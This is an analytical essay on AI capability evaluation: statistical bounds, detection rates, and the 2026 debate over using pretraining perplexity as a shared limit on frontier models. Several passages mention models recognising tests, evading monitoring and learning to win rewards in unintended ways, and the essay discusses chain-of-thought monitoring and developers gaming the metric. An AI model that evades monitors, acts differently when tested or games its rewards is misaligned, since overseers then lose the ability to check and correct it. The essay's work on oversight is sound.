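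According to the statement, systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Some of the affected cryptography had presumably survived many such attempts, so this trust depends on how good the attackers are, and a system that withstands better attackers deserves more of it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who hoped in July that AI attacks would, in the best case, give people real confidence in the problems that survive. Green also thought the timing was good because the world was already moving to new algorithms.

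### What justifies a bound

| Field | Example of a bound | What justifies it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | A proton lifetime above 2.4 × 10^34 years for one kind of decay | A known chance of detecting a decay | The physicists misjudged that chance |
| Aviation | A catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours | Restricted conditions and evidence about the design | An unexpected situation or a hidden design fault |
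| Toxicology | A daily intake of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram | A margin below the dose that harms animals | People are more sensitive than the margin allows |
| Cryptography | An attack needs 2^128 steps | An assumption that a problem is hard | Someone finds a faster method |

None of the works on these fields compares them this way, so the comparison's implications for AI are inferences. AI evaluators can restrict the environment in some cases and leave a margin in others, but for dangerous capabilities they mostly rely on an assumption. They rarely know their detection rate.

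Tests with planted abilities could provide a detection rate. If testers found a planted ability in all 20 models they tested, they could be 95% confident that the detection rate for abilities of that kind was above 86%. Physicists know what a proton decay should look like and can simulate it, but nobody can yet simulate an ability that a future model might acquire by itself. Models also differ from one another in ways that protons do not, so a detection rate from last year's models might not apply to this year's.

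A company can restrict the environment when it builds a narrow product, such as a program that only sorts emails. It can also limit what outside users do with a general-purpose model on its own servers, though with less certainty, because the users write the prompts. If the company publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, it can no longer enforce any restriction.

Evaluators can use a margin whenever a test has a meaningful scale and the model falls well short of the danger level, but they lack a reason to choose a particular size. They could get one by recording how much each model's best result improved in the year after its release, as people found better prompts and scaffolds. If results on one kind of test had rarely more than tripled, a tenfold margin would be defensible for that kind. The margin would still be a convention, like the toxicologists' factor of 100, but it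 would be based on evidence.

Upper bounds on the most dangerous capabilities usually rest on the assumption that nobody will find a much better setup than the evaluators did. This resembles a hardness assumption in cryptography, but it is less well tested. Cryptographers publish precisely stated problems, which experts around the world may attack for decades. A few teams may have only days or weeks to test a new AI model before its release, and a different model often replaces it within months. Decades of public attacks did not reveal the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026, so a few weeks of testing deserve much less confidence.

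Cryptographers had also prepared for their assumptions to fail. The US government had approved new standards that rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027. An AI company that assumes a model lacks a dangerous ability needs a similar fallback, such as the means to restrict or withdraw the model quickly, but it has none once it has published the model's weights.

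## Perplexity as a proposed common measure

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers adopt perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared metric for safety standards. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied that a limit based on perplexity would have serious drawbacks. Perplexity has a precise definition and needs no exam questions, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret it.

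### Loss, perplexity and compression

Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for outputs that score well, such as correct solutions to problems. Cross-entropy loss is the pretrained model's average error on text it has not seen:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss L is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

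Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the next four tokens of a program. The errors, which are the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. They average 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) explains that a perplexity of k means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among k equally likely tokens.

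The mathematics behind this comes from information theory, where Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that predicting text and compressing it are two forms of the same problem. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with probability p, so better predictions allow the same text to be stored in a smaller file. At a loss of 0.99, measured with natural logarithms, a million tokens need about 1.43 million bits. At a loss of 0.76, they need about 1.10 million, or 23% less.

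Loss avoids several problems of question-and-answer benchmarks. Nobody has to write an answer key or choose a grader, because the text supplies the right answers. Guessing does not inflate the result either, because if a token comes next 70% of the time, a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving it a probability of exactly 70%. Loss also measures the size of the compressed text, so it has a true zero and a fixed unit, and it makes sense to say that one model compresses a text 23% better than another.

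That precision applies only to a particular text. Adding easy passages lowers the loss, just as adding easy questions raises a benchmark score. Every text also has some unpredictability that no model can remove, so loss has an unknown floor above zero. On OpenAI's test text, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the remaining avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 17% if it were 0.30.

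The mathematics also does not establish what a lower loss means for capability, partly because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. Take a test with two possible answers to each question. One model is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Another is right 85% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 85%. The less accurate model has the lower loss, 0.42 compared with 0.47. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) work out how much extra accuracy a model needs before extra confidence lowers its loss in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*.

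The same paper, from Google DeepMind, proves that averaging can hide failures. If a language model of a common type can copy one arbitrarily long string of bits correctly and confidently, it must copy some other strings wrongly with almost the same loss. For example, suppose a model copying 1,000 bits assigns 99.9% probability to a zero at every position. Its loss is about 0.001 on a string of all zeros, which it copies correctly, and 0.008 on the same string with a one at the end, which it copies wrongly. A single wrong character can also stop a computer program from working.

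These results are reasons for caution when using loss to make close comparisons or to detect rare errors. Pachocki wants to use it to compare generations of models, and the results do not show that it is a poor guide to those differences.

### Pachocki's case for common limits

OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). For models from GPT-3.5 on, the company measures it on internal code that is kept out of training. Pachocki's post published the results and linked them to the abilities that appeared at each level. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the results, and the perplexities below are calculated from the losses.

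| Model | Loss | Perplexity | What came with it, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further major abilities, not yet known |

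Pachocki argues that benchmarks for specific tasks saturate quickly, whereas perplexity has been a consistent measure for years and a reliable sign of new abilities. He expects it to remain meaningful no matter how much of AI development AI systems take over. KIberblick reports that soon after OpenAI's staff switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research itself as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

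He therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a specific milestone, and then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects the main current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested.

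OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in an essay on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want developers to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and want the limits relaxed as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But they did not specify in the essay where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

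#### What the curve leaves out

The evidence that loss predicts new abilities is a single curve from one company, OpenAI, which matched abilities to the curve after it knew what they were. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki's prediction has the same limitation, because he expects something important to happen between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what. He says today's tests may not cover it.

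The curve also has a long flat stretch. According to the same blog, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3. Time horizons on METR's tasks had been doubling about every seven months, which implies more than 25-fold growth over that period. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years evidently came from later training and from letting models reason for longer, so a regulator who tracked only loss would have seen little of it.

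The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact. OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models have had more training on code. OpenAI also says that the held-out dataset is small, and according to the blog, the curve may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The flat stretch is a problem for the proposal even if it is an artifact, because OpenAI's measurements would then be less reliable than they look. If it is real, loss failed to reflect a great deal of progress.

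### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. However, it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

#### Models with the same loss and different abilities

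Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever a model gains at that stage. Kaplan illustrates this with Anthropic's internal capability index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced the index in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. It follows Epoch's method and combines public benchmarks with Anthropic's own. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives these figures:

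| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. On Epoch AI's public index, which has a similar scale, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, so the first index's values are unlikely to be a quirk of Anthropic's private benchmarks.

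The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is stronger evidence against a limit based on loss. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.026 lower than o3's, but it also scores 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

The figures also give some support to Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 uses long reasoning, and from the first to the second the loss falls from 0.904 to 0.876 while the index rises from 127 to 137. Lower loss may therefore go with higher capability when later training is similar, though two models are not much evidence. Pachocki himself had written that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. He and Kaplan mostly agree about the facts but disagree about how much a limit should depend on this one number.

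#### Raising the loss on purpose

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can change the measured loss by arranging training or formatting the evaluation differently. If a capability limit were based on loss, developers would want a high one, and a bad result is easier to produce than a good one. Benchmarks that trigger legal duties have the same problem.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter z but is otherwise extremely capable. Suppose it gives every token containing a z a probability of one in a billion. The loss on each of these tokens is ln(10⁹), or about 20.7. If one token in 100 contains a z, the average loss rises by about 0.2, which would take a model from 0.76 to roughly 0.97, close to GPT-3.5's loss.

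An auditor who looked at the errors token by token would notice this trick at once. Subtler tricks would be harder to catch, such as leaving some of a company's best code out of pretraining and teaching it to the model afterwards. Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity limit harder to game than a rule requiring developers to write a convincing safety case, because perplexity is at least a concrete number.

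#### A push toward reinforcement learning

The third drawback is that developers who cannot lower the loss any further under the limit will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan's post warns "may be a more dangerous path". This worry is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model can learn to get a high score in ways that its developers did not intend. Anthropic also points out that developers could use the time under a limit to find better training methods, and might then make a sudden jump once the limit was lifted (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

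Rules based on compute have a similar weakness. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on advanced AI assumed larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. But a loss limit, unlike a compute threshold, would still apply if better algorithms let developers train equally good models with less compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus made this point in a personal capacity and judged perplexity a much better basis for rules than compute alone.

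### Why companies cannot compare their losses

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code. If Anthropic's code is more repetitive, the same model would have a lower loss on it than on OpenAI's. Neither company can run its models on the other's test without seeing the code, which it could then train on.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a line of code equally well, each with a total loss of 12. One splits the line into 10 tokens and the other into 15. The first has a loss of 1.2 per token and a perplexity of 3.3, while the second has a loss of 0.8 and a perplexity of 2.2. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit.

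According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare only the slopes of the two curves. Even comparing slopes takes some care. If the total error of both models in the example falls from 12 to 10.8, the first company's loss falls by 0.12 and the second's by 0.08. Both losses fall by 10%, but the percentages would differ if the two companies' texts had different floors.

Don't Worry About the Vase argues that comparability can wait, because changes in loss within each family of models matter most at first. Those changes are enough for the public to see whether progress in pretraining is speeding up, but a common limit would require losses that are comparable across companies. A promise by OpenAI to stop at 0.70 on its own code would be different from a promise by Anthropic to stop at 0.70 on Anthropic's code.

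Researchers can largely solve the problem by running every model on the same new text and correcting for how each one splits it into tokens. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* does this for 19 open-weight reasoning models, using nine datasets of web pages, code and miscellaneous material, all more recent than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, which suggests that OpenAI's choice of code is less of a problem than Ord fears.

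### How much a limit would slow progress

Ivanov wanted to know how fast models would keep improving if nobody could lower their perplexity. The study covered models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. A linear formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from the pretrained model's loss and the finished model's release date, and accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

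At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that a slowdown of this size could still be worthwhile, or even the right amount.

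The real slowdown could be smaller. The estimate comes from a period when developers could improve both stages of training, and under a cap they would concentrate on the second. The data also begin after the first reasoning models appeared, so they omit the largest known gain of this kind. OpenAI gained 22 points at almost the same loss between GPT-4o and o3, in less than a year. At 6.9 points a year, the same gain would take more than three years.

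Independent commentators mostly welcomed the disclosure and were cautious about the limit. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and limit in many possible schemes. Larsen and colleagues analyzed a simple version, in which developers would not train models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but less good than other ways to slow development, and that perplexity could be part of a better scheme.

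### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other developers and work with outside evaluators who audit what companies do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already given figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

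These measures are closer to what people worry about, but they would be harder to standardize. Two companies could count "research performed by AI" in very different ways, and outsiders cannot check the private benchmarks in Anthropic's capability index. An index also has the problems of its component tests, including saturation and developers training for the tests. According to oaoage, Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is still no solid science of alignment.

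The proposal for outside evaluators is probably the more useful part of Kaplan's reply, because it would improve either approach. Constantin and The Rupture Brief both note that Altman and Brockman's essay names nobody to check compliance. Without such a check, each company would measure its own loss on code that nobody else can see, and would have a strong commercial reason to find that the loss was still above the limit.

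### Whether perplexity could serve as a standard

Developers do not yet have a standard procedure for measuring perplexity, but they could agree on one quite easily, without needing a theory of intelligence. An outside body could collect new text, run every company's pretrained models on it and report the loss per byte, since a byte is the same for every model. It would have to keep the text secret while it is in use and replace it regularly. Companies would also have to give the body access to models they do not normally let outsiders use.

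Loss per byte would also be an excellent scale for compression, but it is a much weaker scale for capability. Although the falls from 0.99 to 0.91 and from 0.76 to 0.68 are equally large, there is no reason to think they represent equal gains in what models can do. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to people's reaction times, which are related to intelligence but not proportional to it. Loss does not even rank models correctly when their later training differs, as with GPT-4.5 and o3.

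The companies disagree most about what the number means. Altman and Brockman treat it as an approximation of a model's intelligence, while Kaplan treats it as a forecast of what pretraining alone has achieved. The evidence so far fits Kaplan's narrower reading better. A shared procedure would help researchers test the broader reading by letting them check whether new abilities appear at similar losses in different companies' models, which can't be determined from OpenAI's single curve.

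A cap on loss would not by itself limit capability, because reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning can make a model with a given loss more capable. A regulator would have to assume a limit on those gains. The regulator could leave a margin for them, as toxicologists do, but its size would be hard to justify. A margin of 22 points would cover the gain from GPT-4o to o3 and, at Ivanov's rate, would be enough for about three years, but the gain from the next new training method might be larger than that.

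Perplexity would work better as a trigger for closer examination, without exempting models whose loss is above the agreed level. Developers can forecast loss fairly well from smaller training runs and measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they and their overseers would have time to prepare.

Pachocki's stronger version, in which development stops at the limit, also requires a way to decide when development may resume. If the milestone for resuming is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, someone has to establish that the new monitor catches dangerous behavior, including in models that recognize tests. That requires an estimate of how often the monitor misses such behavior, which evaluators rarely have and which measuring perplexity cannot provide.
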